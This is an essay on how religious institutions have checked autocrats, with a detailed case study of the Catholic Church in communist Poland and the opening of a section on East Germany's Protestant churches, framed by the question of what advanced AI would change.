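# Religious institutions as checks on autocrats, and what advanced AI would change

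## How a religious institution can check an autocrat

Religious institutions have often kept some independence under governments that had crushed most other organisations. In communist Poland and East Germany, and in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, churches still ran their own affairs and held their own meetings while the state banned, absorbed or intimidated parties, unions and newspapers. Opponents of the government, including some who were not religious, made use of the churches' independence and meetings. Elsewhere, churches with similar advantages stayed silent or endorsed the ruler.

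Political scientists were slow to study this subject. In *Faith in Politics*, a review of the field, Bellin (2008) attributes the neglect to a long-standing expectation that religion would fade as societies industrialised. Events such as the Iranian revolution of 1979 made that expectation hard to sustain, but most early studies described single countries, and structured comparison came later. Advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the office, security and persuasion work for which a state now needs people, makes the old cases newly relevant. It might weaken the churches themselves, and it might also let a ruler govern without the people whose cooperation churches have sometimes been able to withdraw.

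An autocrat is a ruler or ruling group that neither free elections nor independent courts can remove. A church checks an autocrat when what its clergy and members do, or might do, makes him give up something he wanted or makes it harder or riskier to get. This is a looser kind of check than a veto, since a church cannot strike down a decree as a constitutional court can, or refuse a budget as a parliament can. Toppling the ruler is the extreme case. A bishop whose phone call frees twenty prisoners has also checked the regime, even if it lasts another thirty years. A sermon against torture is brave, but it is not a check if it neither reduces torture nor makes it harder or riskier for the ruler to continue.

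### Five ways of checking a ruler

The most concrete of these methods is sheltering opponents of the regime, believers or not, by giving them rooms, legal help, money, publicity or physical protection. A police raid on a church usually does a government more harm than a raid on a private flat, because there are witnesses, some of whom may have had no quarrel with the government until then. Religious bodies also shelter opponents outside textbook dictatorships. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes Black churches and Quaker meeting houses as the organisational backbone of the American civil rights movement, which used them to rally and train people against the racial order of the South.

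Churches can also spread information that the state suppresses. Clergy hear about arrests and deaths through their parishes, and they can report them from the pulpit without going through a censor. When they read a fact aloud to a full church, everyone present learns it and, unlike with a leaflet, also learns that their neighbours now know it. People who would never protest alone may act once they can count on their neighbours knowing too.

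Regimes tend to fear a religious institution's ability to gather people more than its other means of checking them. A government can ban political meetings fairly easily, but banning worship antagonises everyone who worships. Religious authority also affects what people will risk once they have assembled. Slater (2009) compared seven Southeast Asian countries and found that democratic uprisings were more likely to emerge and to succeed when "communal elites", the main holders of nationalist and religious authority in a society, sided with the opposition. He objects to explaining democratisation only by class and economic conditions, because appeals to faith and nation help to start dangerous protests and keep them going.

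Clergy can also mediate. The political scientist Daniel Philpott (2014), in *Religion*, counts private negotiation with authoritarian leaders and the brokering of peace agreements among the ways religious groups have helped transitions. He, Monica Duffy Toft and Timothy Samuel Shah examined 26 peace negotiations held since the end of the Cold War, and report in the online magazine Public Discourse that religious actors had a strong mediating role in 11, a weak one in 11 and no significant one in four. Those were mostly talks to end civil wars, so the figures show that armed enemies often accept clergy as mediators. They are weaker evidence about a ruler who faces an unarmed opposition and may see no need to talk. Mediation is also hard to combine with public criticism, because a bishop who has called the ruler a criminal makes a poor mediator.

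The last way is to deny the ruler moral approval. Autocrats court religious leaders to get that approval. A commentary in Sojourners, a Christian magazine, observes that religious communities have given authoritarian regimes moral cover as well as inspiring movements against them. Clergy can also refuse that cover, as Brazil's bishops did in 2023 when, according to Waging Nonviolence, they denounced the attempt to keep Jair Bolsonaro in power by a coup. Refusing takes a church little organisation, and its effect is very hard to measure. Any effect probably comes through subordinates, such as a conscript or election clerk deciding whether to carry out an order.

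### Where autonomy comes from

All five depend to some extent on autonomy, which is a religious body's ability to choose its leaders, spend its money and speak without the state's permission. Autonomy comes in degrees. Nathan Brown, in *Authoritarianism and religion come around again*, points out that religion is part of many state structures, from schools and public broadcasting to the regulation of charities, and that rulers do not always control the state institutions formally under them. A cleric on the public payroll may therefore still act independently of the ruler, though he is less likely to.

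Three things do most of the work of keeping a religious body autonomous, and they guard against different attacks.

Independent income protects a religious institution against financial pressure. A government that pays priests' salaries can stop paying them, and everyone involved knows this even if no one makes a threat. An institution funded by collections, rents, school fees and gifts from abroad avoids this dependence, although its money is usually held in banks that the government regulates.

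A transnational hierarchy is a chain of religious authority whose head is outside the autocrat's territory, such as the papacy. This makes it harder for a ruler to control the local church by installing a docile archbishop. He can jail the current one, but someone beyond his reach chooses the successor. The hierarchy also gives local clergy a foreign audience and a superior who can refuse a bargain they might feel forced to accept.

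Committed believers are members who keep taking part and giving even when it requires sacrifice. They make a religious institution harder to replace. A state can found a rival church with its own bishops, buildings and budget, but the rival will be of little use if people don't attend. Committed believers also donate again after the state confiscates the institution's money, so its sources of strength overlap.

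None of the three offers much defence against infiltration, in which the state places or recruits secret agents inside a religious body. A priest recruited by the security service keeps his stipend, his place in the hierarchy and the affection of his parish.

Philpott, in *Christianity and Democracy* (2004), gives a partly different list. He finds that the Catholic Church was most likely to have a strong influence on democratisation where it was separate from the state in its governance, transnational links, domestic alliances and identification with the nation. Governance and transnational links belong to autonomy as defined here. Domestic alliances and identification with the nation fit better under reach, because they determine how many people outside the congregation will listen.

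### Philpott's argument

In *Explaining the Political Ambivalence of Religion*, Philpott (2007) seeks to explain why religious actors promote democracy in some places and support violence or dictatorship in others, a pattern that differences between faiths do not account for. He proposes two factors. The first is differentiation, the degree to which religious bodies and the state are independent of each other in their basic authority. The second is political theology, the ideas a religious body holds about legitimate political authority and justice.

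The argument is that a religious body with little independence will seldom oppose the ruler, whatever its scriptures teach. Some bodies are close to the state and have little incentive to support democracy. Toft, Philpott and Shah give the Argentine Catholic Church in the late 1970s and the Buddhist monastic order in Sri Lanka as examples in their Public Discourse summary of *God's Century* (2011). Other bodies are too weakened by repression to act, as the Orthodox churches were in the Soviet Union. Independence gives clergy both the means to act and something of their own to defend against the state.

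How a religious institution uses its independence depends on its political theology. An independent church that teaches obedience to whoever governs may do no more than run its parishes well, while one that teaches that people have rights no government may take away becomes a base for opposition. Philpott therefore expects religious institutions to support democratisation when they have both independence and a democratic political theology, and to do so much less when either is missing.

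Catholicism comes close to a natural test because its churches in many countries share one doctrine. When the Church embraced religious freedom and other human rights at the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965, the new teaching applied to every national church. Yet Philpott's 2004 essay finds that Catholic influence on democratisation was strong in Poland, Lithuania, Spain, the Philippines and Brazil but weak in Argentina. Shared doctrine cannot explain this variation, but differences in the churches' ties to their governments might. This seems to be the strongest part of the theory.

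### The evidence, and its main weakness

Toft, Philpott and Shah found that religious actors contributed to 48 of 78 cases of democratisation between 1972 and 2009, or about 62 per cent. Their own summary describes the contribution as strong in all 48. *The Positive Potential of Religion for Democracy*, a 2014 Telos Press conference paper that cites their book page by page, reports that religious actors led in only 30 of the 48. They presumably played a supporting part in the rest. Those 30 cases are 38 per cent of the 78, which is the better measure of how often religion was near the centre of events.

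The same paper describes a pattern called conflictual independence, in which the regime tries to deny a religious body its freedom but the body resists enough to keep control of worship, education and appointments. Poland's Catholic Church and the large Muslim movements under Suharto in Indonesia are the standard examples. Bodies of this kind tended to be the ones that supported democratisation.

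All 78 countries in the count democratised. Because the count leaves out autonomous churches under dictatorships that survived, it cannot show how likely an autonomous church is to make a difference. The evidence is also heavily Catholic. At least one Catholic actor took part in 36 of the 48 cases, and in 18 of those no other religious actor did. Catholic churches acquired a democratic political theology in the 1960s and have had a transnational hierarchy for far longer, so it is hard to tell how much of their record is due to each.

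A more serious problem is that a church's independence may be a result of a regime's weakness as well as a cause of it. A government with too few officials and informers to supervise twenty thousand parishes will mostly leave the church alone, and it is also likely to fall. Anyone comparing countries would then find that independent churches and democratisation occur together, even if the clergy had done nothing to bring about the change.

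Research on Southeast Asia suggests this worry is real. Howe (2019), in *How State Capacity Matters*, argues that a state's relative capacity shapes the strategies authoritarian elites use against religious organisations. *To co-opt or coerce?* (2021) compares Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, whose ruling parties all began with a Marxist-Leninist commitment to curbing religion but then treated it differently. It attributes the difference to the strength of each state's apparatus. Philpott himself wrote in 2014 that authoritarian governments establish and maintain their rule by suppressing threatening religious groups. If only capable governments succeed in this, autonomous churches will be concentrated under weak ones.

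Slater offers a partial answer. He traces the autonomy of communal elites to long processes of political development, and autonomy with roots that deep is unlikely to be a by-product of the current ruler's recent troubles. But the same long history may also have left the country with a weak state. The objection probably weakens the cross-national count more than the theory, because we can learn from a single country's history, but not from a count, whether the church was already independent when the state was strong and whether the ruler tried hard to subdue it and failed. The best evidence Philpott could have is conflictual independence under a capable police state.

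### Autonomy, willingness and leverage

Philpott (2014) argues that religious groups can be powerful forces for democratisation when they are independent in practice and inclined to oppose the regime. These two conditions leave open whether anything the group does would hurt the ruler.

A religious institution's willingness to oppose an autocrat depends on more than its political theology. Bellin describes a school of scholars who treat churches rather like firms, concerned with survival and market share, and Anthony Gill applied this idea to Latin American bishops. Newer work gives it some support. Lotfy's *Religious Institutions' Stances towards Autocratization in the Post-Third Wave Period* (2023) examined how 52 dominant religious institutions responded to autocratic practices meant to keep a regime in power, in the years after the "third wave" of democratisations that began in the 1970s.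 Institutions with a stronger religious monopoly were less likely to object. Those that had supported democracy during the third wave were more likely to, but their past support made little difference where the monopoly was strong. Religion in Public's *Do Catholic Churches Defend Democracy?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Catholic churches facing alleged electoral manipulation, and finds that government support for the religion is also a predictor. A rich and unchallenged church may therefore have the autonomy to oppose an autocrat but little willingness to do so.

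Leverage is the damage a religious body can do to a ruler, chiefly through people who stop cooperating, since no ruler governs alone. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Resisting Authoritarianism* describes a scheme by Robert Helvey, an adviser to the Burmese democracy movement in the 1990s, in which nine "pillars of support" give a government its resources and legitimacy. Religious organisations are one pillar, and civil servants, police and soldiers are others. A church has the most leverage when its members also staff the other pillars. In a related argument, Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022) say that some episodes of resistance end in democracy because of durable organisations that grow out of everyday relationships and do not exist to compete for power, such as religious bodies and trade unions.

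A church can be autonomous and willing to oppose a ruler but have almost no leverage over him, as an invented case shows. A ruler lives off a gas field run by foreign contractors, and he recruits his guard from a coastal province of a different faith. A church in the highlands has 300,000 members. It owns its land, a synod abroad appoints its bishops, and it teaches that rulers answer to God for stolen votes. When the ruler cancels an election, every priest reads out a letter condemning him and the members stop work for a month. The barley rots, but the gas keeps flowing and the guard still gets paid. The ruler doesn't arrest the bishops because it isn't worth the trouble, and he may even tolerate the church's autonomy because it is harmless. If five thousand of the members worked at the gas terminal and nothing else about the church changed, the same letter could cut off his income within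 a week, unless he had machines that could run the terminal without them.

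## Poland, 1945 to 1989

Poland comes close to providing a test that a count of democratisations cannot. After defeating its armed and political opponents, the communist government tried hard for about eight years to take over the Catholic Church. It failed, then spent three decades trying to confine a church that still ran its own affairs and raised its own money. In the 1980s, priests and parishes gave the opposition rooms, lawyers and food, while the country's senior bishop repeatedly told it to calm down.

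### The attack and the truce

The communists mostly left the Church alone at first. *Actions against the Catholic Church in Polish People’s Republic till 1953* describes their restraint between 1944 and 1948 as tactical, because they wanted to eliminate the opposition parties and the armed underground first. By then the Church was the only independent social institution left. Catholics also made up a larger share of the population than before the war. The German occupiers had murdered most of Poland's Jews, and the new borders and the expulsion of the Germans removed the other large minorities, so almost everyone who remained was Polish and at least nominally Catholic.

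Alexander Tomsky's *Poland's Church on the Road to Gdansk* describes how the state banned the church press, took over Catholic schools, charities and even some hospitals, and sent agents into monasteries and seminaries. By 1953, he writes, it had imprisoned several hundred priests and eight bishops. Tomsky wrote in 1981 and openly took the Church's side, but the outline of these years isn't controversial.

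Stefan Wyszyński, who became primate (the head of the Polish bishops) in 1948, began by bargaining with the regime. In a 1950 agreement he recognised its right to govern and gave up the Church's traditional claim to speak on economic, social and political matters. In return he hoped to keep religious lessons in schools, the Catholic University of Lublin, and control of seminaries and appointments. This was a large surrender by the standards of later Polish Catholic memory. Tomsky thinks the agreement saved the Church, because a more stubborn primate might have provoked the state into destroying the Church's structure when people were too exhausted by the war to defend it.

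The bargain broke down in 1953, when the government issued a decree that gave it power over the appointment of bishops. Wyszyński replied in a letter to Bolesław Bierut, the communist leader, which Poles remember as *non possumus* ("we cannot"). He wrote that if outsiders prevented the bishops from appointing suitable people, the bishops would leave the posts empty. Anyone who accepted a church office from outside the Church would be excommunicated. The bishops would suffer personally rather than put the Church's jurisdiction under the state.

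The memorial made the decree much less useful. The government could still name a bishop, but his priests and parishioners would have had to take instructions from a man the Church had expelled. The police arrested Wyszyński that September, and the government held him without trial for three years. The remaining bishops swore an oath of loyalty to the state, which gave the government a formal victory.

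The government then gave up much of its control over the Church. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev's speech against Stalin threw the communist parties of Eastern Europe into crisis, and Władysław Gomułka, a communist whom the previous leadership had imprisoned, took over in Warsaw. Gomułka needed calm, so he freed Wyszyński and the imprisoned priests, let religious lessons back into schools, and replaced the state's power to appoint church leaders with a power to veto appointments. Wyszyński supported him, although Pope Pius XII had warned Catholics not to trust coexistence with communists.

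This sequence only partly addresses the concern that churches stay independent merely because regimes are weak. The government that made the concessions of 1956 was in trouble. But the Church was worth bargaining with only because enough of its organisation had survived under a state that was jailing bishops and had already destroyed every rival organisation.

### Money and membership

Gomułka's truce with the Church lasted about six months, according to Tomsky. The pressure that followed was mostly administrative, and much of it targeted the Church's income.

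Parliament had already voted in March 1950 to confiscate all church estates except small farms run by priests, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Polish Church Estates To Be Confiscated* (1950). Concordat Watch, which campaigns against church privileges, puts the loss at 87,000 hectares. The same law set up a Church Fund that was supposed to return the revenue to religious purposes, but the state's office for religious affairs controlled the money. *The Expenditure of the Church Fund Resources in the Years 1950-1989* finds that none of it went to the charitable work the law had promised. Mateusz Opaliński, who studied church building in the Łódź diocese, found that officials used grants from the Fund to reward priests for loyalty.

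The government subsidized clergy who cooperated, but most of the Church received no subsidy and lived almost entirely on voluntary gifts. By taking the Church's estates, the government, probably without intending to, left itself little to threaten except the Sunday collection, which came in small sums from millions of people.

The state taxed church collections heavily and assessed seminaries as luxury hotels. From 1962 to 1972 it required church bodies to keep account books and inventories for the tax authorities. Łysko's study of public fundraising under Gomułka, *Zbiórki publiczne na rzecz Kościoła rzymskokatolickiego*, describes a ban on collecting money outside church buildings, with penalties for the collectors and confiscation of what they had raised. The Church responded by getting better at collecting illegally and hiding the proceeds. Totals for parish income in these years are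 therefore unreliable, since the people who knew the figures had good reasons not to write them down.

Opaliński found that lay Catholics in the Łódź diocese paid most of the cost of new churches through collections they organised themselves, at the risk of a fine. In the diocese of Przemyśl, in the south-east, lay Catholics built more than a hundred churches without permission in the 1970s. Villagers told the authorities that they were putting up farm buildings. The police cordoned off whole areas and cut off water and electricity, and the bishop, Ignacy Tokarczuk, came at night to consecrate the finished churches.

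In ordinary years, foreign money mattered less to the Polish Church than its ties to Rome might suggest. Parish priests in Łódź had trouble raising construction funds through contacts abroad. Foreign aid became important under martial law in the 1980s, when the Church distributed Western food and supplies, but most of it went to people in need rather than to the Church itself.

The Polish clergy avoided the dependence on the state that priests faced in neighboring Czechoslovakia. The government there paid every Catholic priest and, according to Tomsky, dismissed those who tried to spread their faith and rewarded those who neglected their duties. Czechoslovak bishops put state propaganda into their pastoral letters. Catholics in both countries had the same pope and doctrine, so the contrast fits the idea that independent income protects a church. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect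 of income, because Polish Catholicism also had a much stronger link with national identity, which helps to explain why people were willing to fund the Church.

Attendance figures give some sense of how many Poles took part. Since 1980 every parish has counted the people at Mass on one Sunday a year. *Church attendance in Poland stable at 30% but school religion participation continues* (Notes from Poland, 2025) gives the results as a share of Catholics required to attend, which excludes children of seven and under and people too frail to go. Attendance peaked at 57 per cent in 1982, the first full year of martial law, and was 29.6 per cent in 2024.

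By the 1980s, however, most people risked very little by going to Mass, so the 57 per cent overstates the number of believers committed enough to take risks for their faith. The villagers of Przemyśl are better evidence of that commitment, but no one counted them.

### Rome and the patriot priests

Rome's control over appointments strengthened the Church in most of Poland but weakened it in the west. The Allies had moved the country's borders westward in 1945, and the communists expelled the German population of the new lands, including the bishops. The Vatican refused to name Polish successors. *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, a working draft by Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019), describes how the government then put clergy of its own choosing in charge of the vacant dioceses and demanded that Rome recognise them as bishops.

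The government also sought support among ordinary priests. On 1 September 1949 it created a section for them within the official veterans' organisation, and the section's members became known as the "patriot priests". The government planned to eventually have about 1,000 communist sympathisers in the clergy, roughly a tenth of all priests in Poland.

The Ministry of Public Security, which ran the secret police, inspired and organised the network. It looked for priests who were in open conflict with their bishops, and for priests who had survived Nazi camps or Gestapo arrest, because it expected the survivors to be grateful to the communists as liberators. Recruits declared that they agreed with the bishops on faith but stood with the people in politics. Their magazines advised priests on how to work current affairs into a sermon and suggested subjects such as the six-year economic plan, respect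 for collective property and the campaign against the Colorado beetle.

Rome responded with excommunication, its heaviest penalty. By November 1951 the pope had excommunicated two of the movement's leaders, Jan Czuj and Edmund Konarski. He then extended the penalty to contributors to its magazines, who began to write anonymously, so he excommunicated an entire editorial board. The patriot priests started another magazine under a new title, and Rome issued more excommunications. When a third magazine appeared, Rome did nothing. Excommunication evidently had little force against priests protected by the state, although Wyszyński relied on the same threat in his 1953 memorial.

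The patriot priests' movement lost most of its power when the state withdrew its protection. In 1956 the Vatican appointed new bishops in the west, and over the next few years the bishops moved patriot priests out of important parishes. Some priests refused to go even when Wyszyński threatened them with excommunication. In 1961 the government's office for religious affairs still classed about 8 per cent of the clergy as sympathetic to communism.

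### What the infiltration achieved

The patriot priests never captured the Church. In *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (Journal of Politics, 2022), Nalepa and Pop-Eleches asked whether the priests had still done damage that nobody could see from the outside.

Some researchers start from the premise that certain parishes were easier to infiltrate than others. In many of the areas Poland gained in the west and north, over 90 per cent of the people had arrived after the war, compared with under 10 per cent in most of the east. Neighbours in a resettled village hardly knew each other and had no history with the priest. An agent could therefore take over a parish without seeming more of an outsider than anyone else, and an honest priest had to wonder which of his new parishioners might report him.

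To measure infiltration, they estimated the share of patriot priests in each of Poland's 49 provinces, using historical work based on Radio Free Europe reports from 1949 to 1956. They also compiled a database of bishops and administrators to identify dioceses that the regime's allies had run. They measured how vulnerable the local church had been by combining whether the area lacked a proper bishop after the war, how many of its people were migrants, and how many years it had belonged to an independent Polish state between 1795 and 1939.

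The data on political attitudes come from seven surveys conducted from June 1985 to January 1989 by CBOS, a state pollster. The government had created CBOS after the rise of Solidarity, the independent trade union, because secret police reports had failed to warn it of popular discontent. Respondents stated how far they supported the communist party and how far they supported the opposition. Net support for the regime is the first score minus the second.

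If churchgoing made Poles more hostile to communism, people who went to church regularly should have scored lower on support for it than people in similar circumstances who did not. If the patriot priests had blunted the Church's message, this gap should have been narrower in provinces where there had been many of them. Comparing gaps is better than comparing average opinion across provinces, because western Poland might have been friendlier to the regime for reasons unrelated to the clergy.

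The published results support both parts of the argument. The vulnerability of the local church helped determine where infiltration succeeded, even when tested against competing explanations such as modernisation and the legacy of the empires that had once divided Poland. The results also suggest that secret agents weakened the Church's ability to shape the political attitudes of frequent churchgoers. A state can therefore apparently weaken a church's political influence on people who keep attending.

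This is probably the best quantitative evidence on what infiltration does to a religious body, but it has limits. The surveys took place some thirty years after the campaign, so the effect might be a lasting influence on people who heard the patriot priests when young, or it might come from regime sympathisers who were still in the parishes in the 1980s. There are no figures on how many sympathisers remained after 1961. Parishes of strangers were also more vulnerable to infiltration, and they might have passed on less anti-communist feeling even without it. With only 49 provinces, it is hard to separate the two effects completely.

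Many patriot priests were also fairly open about their affiliation. They belonged to a named organisation, and some signed articles, but parishioners often couldn't see that the secret police recruited and directed them. The agents of later decades were better hidden. Department IV of the security service, the SB, dealt with the churches and recruited individual priests who stayed in good standing with their bishops. In January 2007 Stanisław Wielgus resigned as archbishop of Warsaw, on the day of his installation Mass, after admitting past contacts with communist intelligence. Evidence about the 1950s campaign is only indirectly relevant to informers like these, and even less directly relevant to any automated monitoring that might replace them.

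### The pope and Solidarity

In the 1970s the government tried to bypass Wyszyński in another way, by dealing directly with Rome. It cultivated the Vatican diplomats Agostino Casaroli and Luigi Poggi, who favoured détente, and used their visits in its propaganda while continuing to censor Catholic papers and conscript seminarians. A government can evidently use a foreign hierarchy to bypass local bishops, although that hierarchy can also protect them. State propaganda had also presented Cardinal Karol Wojtyła of Kraków as open to dialogue and Wyszyński as intransigent. In October 1978 the cardinals elected Wojtyła pope, as John Paul II, and the government could no longer use Rome to bypass Wyszyński.

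Pope John Paul II visited Poland in June 1979. Millions of people turned out over nine days, and church volunteers rather than the police did much of the work of keeping order. He did not call for protest. People who were there often say the visit mattered because they saw how many of them there were. A letter read aloud in a full church has the same effect on a far smaller scale. Nobody can measure how much the visit contributed to the strike fourteen months later, when workers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and put a portrait of the pope on the gates.

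The strikes of August 1980 produced Solidarity, which soon had close to ten million members. *The Church between Eternity and Solidarity* (2021), a chapter from a history of Poland in the 1980s, argues that the movement would not have taken the form it did without the Church, the primate and the Polish pope, though it acknowledges that the Church's exact position cannot be assessed empirically. The Church does seem to have shaped the movement. Priests said Mass in the shipyards, and religious symbols let the strikers express themselves in terms the party could not easily call anti-Polish. But Solidarity's early organisers included secular dissidents and workers who had been setting up illegal unions since the late 1970s, and the movement did not grow out of parish committees. The primate, Wyszyński, preached restraint during the strikes.

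The Church also gained from Solidarity. Pressure from the union won it concessions that years of negotiation had not, including radio broadcasts of Sunday Mass. Luxmoore's *The Polish Church under Martial Law* describes the bishops as mediators in this period, supporting the union's claims while urging it not to challenge the party's hold on power. In late 1981 they proposed a coalition government that would keep the party's leading role but include independents. Solidarity had depended on the Church for moral support and mediation, and had its own offices and newspapers for everything else. It lost these overnight when the government imposed martial law in December 1981.

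### Shelter under martial law

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law. The army and police interned about 5,000 people, suspended the unions and banned public gatherings. The authorities also interned several priests and shut down Catholic newspapers and clubs, but they left the churches open, so churches were almost the only places where a crowd could legally meet.

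Much of the parishes' help was practical. Within weeks the Church had access to the internment centres, where it provided food, clothing and pastoral visits. It gave the prisoners' families legal aid, counselling and news of where their relatives were. It soon also helped people the police had never detained. The government demanded loyalty oaths from state employees, and church sources claimed that by early February more than 200,000 had lost their jobs for refusing to renounce Solidarity. Priests collected money to pay demonstrators' court fines. The bishops' relief body, the Primate's Aid Committee, worked from a convent next to St Martin's Church in Warsaw.

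Parishes also lent out rooms. Actors boycotting state theatres performed in churches, and independent cultural and educational groups met there, often because parishioners had pressed a hesitant priest to allow it. St Bridget's in Gdańsk became a regular meeting place for Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, and his advisers. Adam Michnik, a secular intellectual of the left, regularly spoke outside it. Hlebowicz's *From Pilgrimage to Pilgrimage* draws on security service files from the later 1980s in which officers complain about lecture series, discussions and "services for the homeland", and about bishops who would not discipline the clergy responsible.

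Church premises were still not safe. On 3 May 1983 police raided the Aid Committee and injured at least six of its workers. They abducted four others and dumped them in a forest outside the city. Eleven days later Grzegorz Przemyk, the teenage son of an aid worker, died after police detained him. About 15,000 people came to his funeral.

Jerzy Popiełuszko, a chaplain to the Warsaw steelworks, was the best-known of the Solidarity priests. From 1982 he said a monthly Mass for the Homeland at the city's church of St Stanisław Kostka. His sermons dealt with truth, fear and the dignity of workers, and he mentioned Solidarity by name, which newspapers could do only to attack it. Thousands of people attended, and those who couldn't get inside listened over loudspeakers. Cassettes of the sermons circulated around the country.

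On 19 October 1984 three officers of the Interior Ministry stopped Father Jerzy Popiełuszko's car, beat him and threw him into the Vistula. They worked for the department that dealt with the churches. Hundreds of thousands of people attended his funeral, and the government, which normally protected its policemen, put the three killers and one of their superiors on public trial. A court convicted all four in February 1985. The murder may have been meant to silence the clergy, but it gave the opposition a martyr. Three more priests with opposition links died in suspicious circumstances in 1989, and Hlebowicz thinks many signs point to the secret police.

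### Ally or stabiliser

Hlebowicz rejects two accounts of the Church that still circulate in Poland. In one, the Church stood unconditionally with Solidarity until the country was free. In the other, it legitimised the communists by talking to them, held back independent activity and eased party officials' exit from power. Both accounts depend heavily on how one judges Józef Glemp, who became primate after Wyszyński's death in 1981.

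Much of the evidence supports Glemp's critics. On the first day of martial law he preached that nothing was worth more than human life and begged Poles not to fight each other. The sermon did not mention Solidarity, and state radio broadcast it repeatedly for two days. In November 1982 he opposed a strike called by the union's underground leadership. Two days before the strike was due, he met Jaruzelski, who confirmed that the pope could visit the following June. The response to the strike call was mixed, and the authorities claimed a victory. Later that month Glemp asked actors to end their boycott, and the government dissolved their union the next day.

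More than two hundred priests met Józef Glemp, the Polish primate, in Warsaw on 7 December 1982. The meeting ended in uproar, with some of them accusing him of making a deal with the state. Their suspicion was understandable, since according to Luxmoore the Church had more new churches under construction in early 1982 than at any time since the Second World War.

But within a week of the crackdown, the bishops had also called for the release of all internees and the restoration of Solidarity. Glemp condemned the loyalty oaths in an open letter. When it became clear in the autumn of 1982 that parliament was about to outlaw the union, he cancelled a meeting with Jaruzelski. He was cautious partly because he believed, as many people did, that open resistance would bring in Soviet troops or put harder men in Jaruzelski's place. He may have been wrong, but the fear was not absurd in 1982.

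The church's conduct from 1983 to 1987 is harder to defend as a way of preventing bloodshed, because martial law had ended and the immediate danger had passed. In September 1983 Glemp said that "we must abandon the word Solidarity". Hlebowicz explains that Glemp had concluded that the union's approach had failed, and that any national understanding would need other organisations under the bishops' patronage. Some bishops disagreed, but Glemp's view set their general policy. If it had prevailed everywhere, the regime would have faced a strong church and no independent union, an arrangement it could have tolerated for a long time.

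Glemp's caution did not prevail everywhere, because a primate has limited control over what happens in a parish hall. Luxmoore suggests that the spread of authority after Wyszyński's death helped, since bishops and local priests could respond differently to different pressures. Glemp's caution may also have given the bolder priests some protection, though not reliably. The regime wanted his help in keeping the country calm, and it would have lost that help by storming churches all over Poland. But his own Aid Committee was raided about six weeks before the papal visit he had worked hard to secure, and Popiełuszko was murdered when Glemp was at his most accommodating.

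The regime's behaviour also suggests that the Church had less leverage of its own than either account assumes. Jaruzelski listened to the bishops when he feared unrest. In October 1982 he judged that he had the country under control, and parliament banned Solidarity despite the Church's objections. His concern was strikes, which the bishops could influence only slightly.

Pope John Paul II changed the bishops' line. In June 1987, on his third visit as pope, he said Mass for a huge crowd in Gdańsk, which the authorities had tried to keep off his itinerary, and told them that no struggle could be stronger than solidarity. Thousands demonstrated behind Solidarity's banner afterwards. The security service concluded in a report a few days later that he had greatly strengthened Wałęsa and that activists now felt entitled to work in the open. From then on, Hlebowicz writes, the Polish bishops mediated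 between the government and Solidarity and took the union's side at key moments. Glemp refused Jaruzelski's invitations to join reforms that would have bypassed the union.

The Vatican did more for the opposition in these years than keep the Polish church independent. Cardinal Glemp already had that independence and was using it to move away from Solidarity, until Pope John Paul II, whom Jaruzelski could neither appoint nor dismiss, pulled him back.

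### The talks and the election of 1989

Strikes in the spring and summer of 1988 led the government to negotiate with the opposition. Talks began on 31 August, and clergy attended all the important meetings. Wałęsa's side wanted them there so it could point to their presence when anti-communist radicals accused it of selling out, while the communists hoped the bishops would guarantee any agreement. Bishop Tadeusz Gocłowski of Gdańsk later described himself as a witness who spoke up only when someone misremembered an earlier agreement. Hlebowicz finds this too modest, because the Church was also negotiating for itself.

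The Church benefited from the negotiations. On 17 May 1989, during the election campaign that resulted from the talks, parliament passed three laws that gave the Church legal personality, the right to run its own organisations and media, and a basis for reclaiming property. The government believed that these concessions would keep the Church neutral. The bishops remained formally neutral but did little to restrain their priests, who lent Solidarity's candidates halls and notice boards, announced the formation of election committees at Mass, and helped to collect signatures and money. In some places a candidate whom the parish priest disliked never reached the ballot. The security service estimated that the opposition was campaigning in about 70 per cent of the religious buildings in Warsaw and its surrounding province.

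Solidarity won every seat that the agreement allowed it to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the new senate. Mieczysław Rakowski, the prime minister, called the Church the main culprit. He was looking for someone to blame, and the scale of the defeat owed much to voters' opinion of his party and to Moscow's decision not to rescue it. But he was right that the Church helped Solidarity organise. The union had been illegal until April and had two months to organise a national campaign, which it could do because there was a parish in nearly every village.

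In November 1989, almost 90 per cent of Poles told the pollster CBOS that the Church served society well. By the end of 1992, when Poles had their own parties, unions and newspapers, only 46 per cent approved of what the Church was doing.

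## East Germany, 1978 to 1989

The Protestant churches of East Germany had far less protection than the Polish Church. No pope appointed their bishops, their membership was collapsing, and their leaders had publicly accepted a place inside a socialist state. Yet the biggest demonstrations against that state in 1989 grew out of Monday prayers at a Lutheran church in Leipzig. The prayers had begun in 1982 with seven people. Either a church can do without some of the protections that mattered in Poland, or the East German churches had substitutes for them.

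### Members, money and legal standing

The main Protestant body, the Evangelical Church, consisted of eight regional churches. Ramet's *Protestantism in East Germany, 1949-1989* puts its membership at 14.2 million in 1946, 10.1 million in 1964 and about 6.4 million in 1986, in a country of some 16 million people. An institute of the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) thought the real number was even lower. Much of the loss came from pressure on the young. In 1954 the SED introduced the Jugendweihe, an atheist rival to confirmation, and within four years most teenagers took part. Young Christians who refused often lost their chance of a university place.

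The decline was less damaging than it looks. In the small regional church of Anhalt, membership fell by 69 per cent between 1955 and 1985, and confirmations fell from 6,311 a year to 549, but communions fell by only 43 per cent. Many of those who left had presumably seldom come to church, and the average member took communion about twice as often as before. East Germany still had committed believers, though far fewer than Poland.

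The Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), which covered both German states, was the churches' nearest equivalent to a transnational hierarchy. The East German government set out to break this tie. In the late 1950s it stopped dealing with clergy who lived in the West and barred Otto Dibelius, the bishop of Berlin-Brandenburg, from entering the country. In April 1967 a synod, or church parliament, refused to split the EKD. A year later a new constitution required churches to operate within East German law, and in June 1969 the eastern churches formed a separate federation. The Polish government never managed to separate the country's bishops from Rome.

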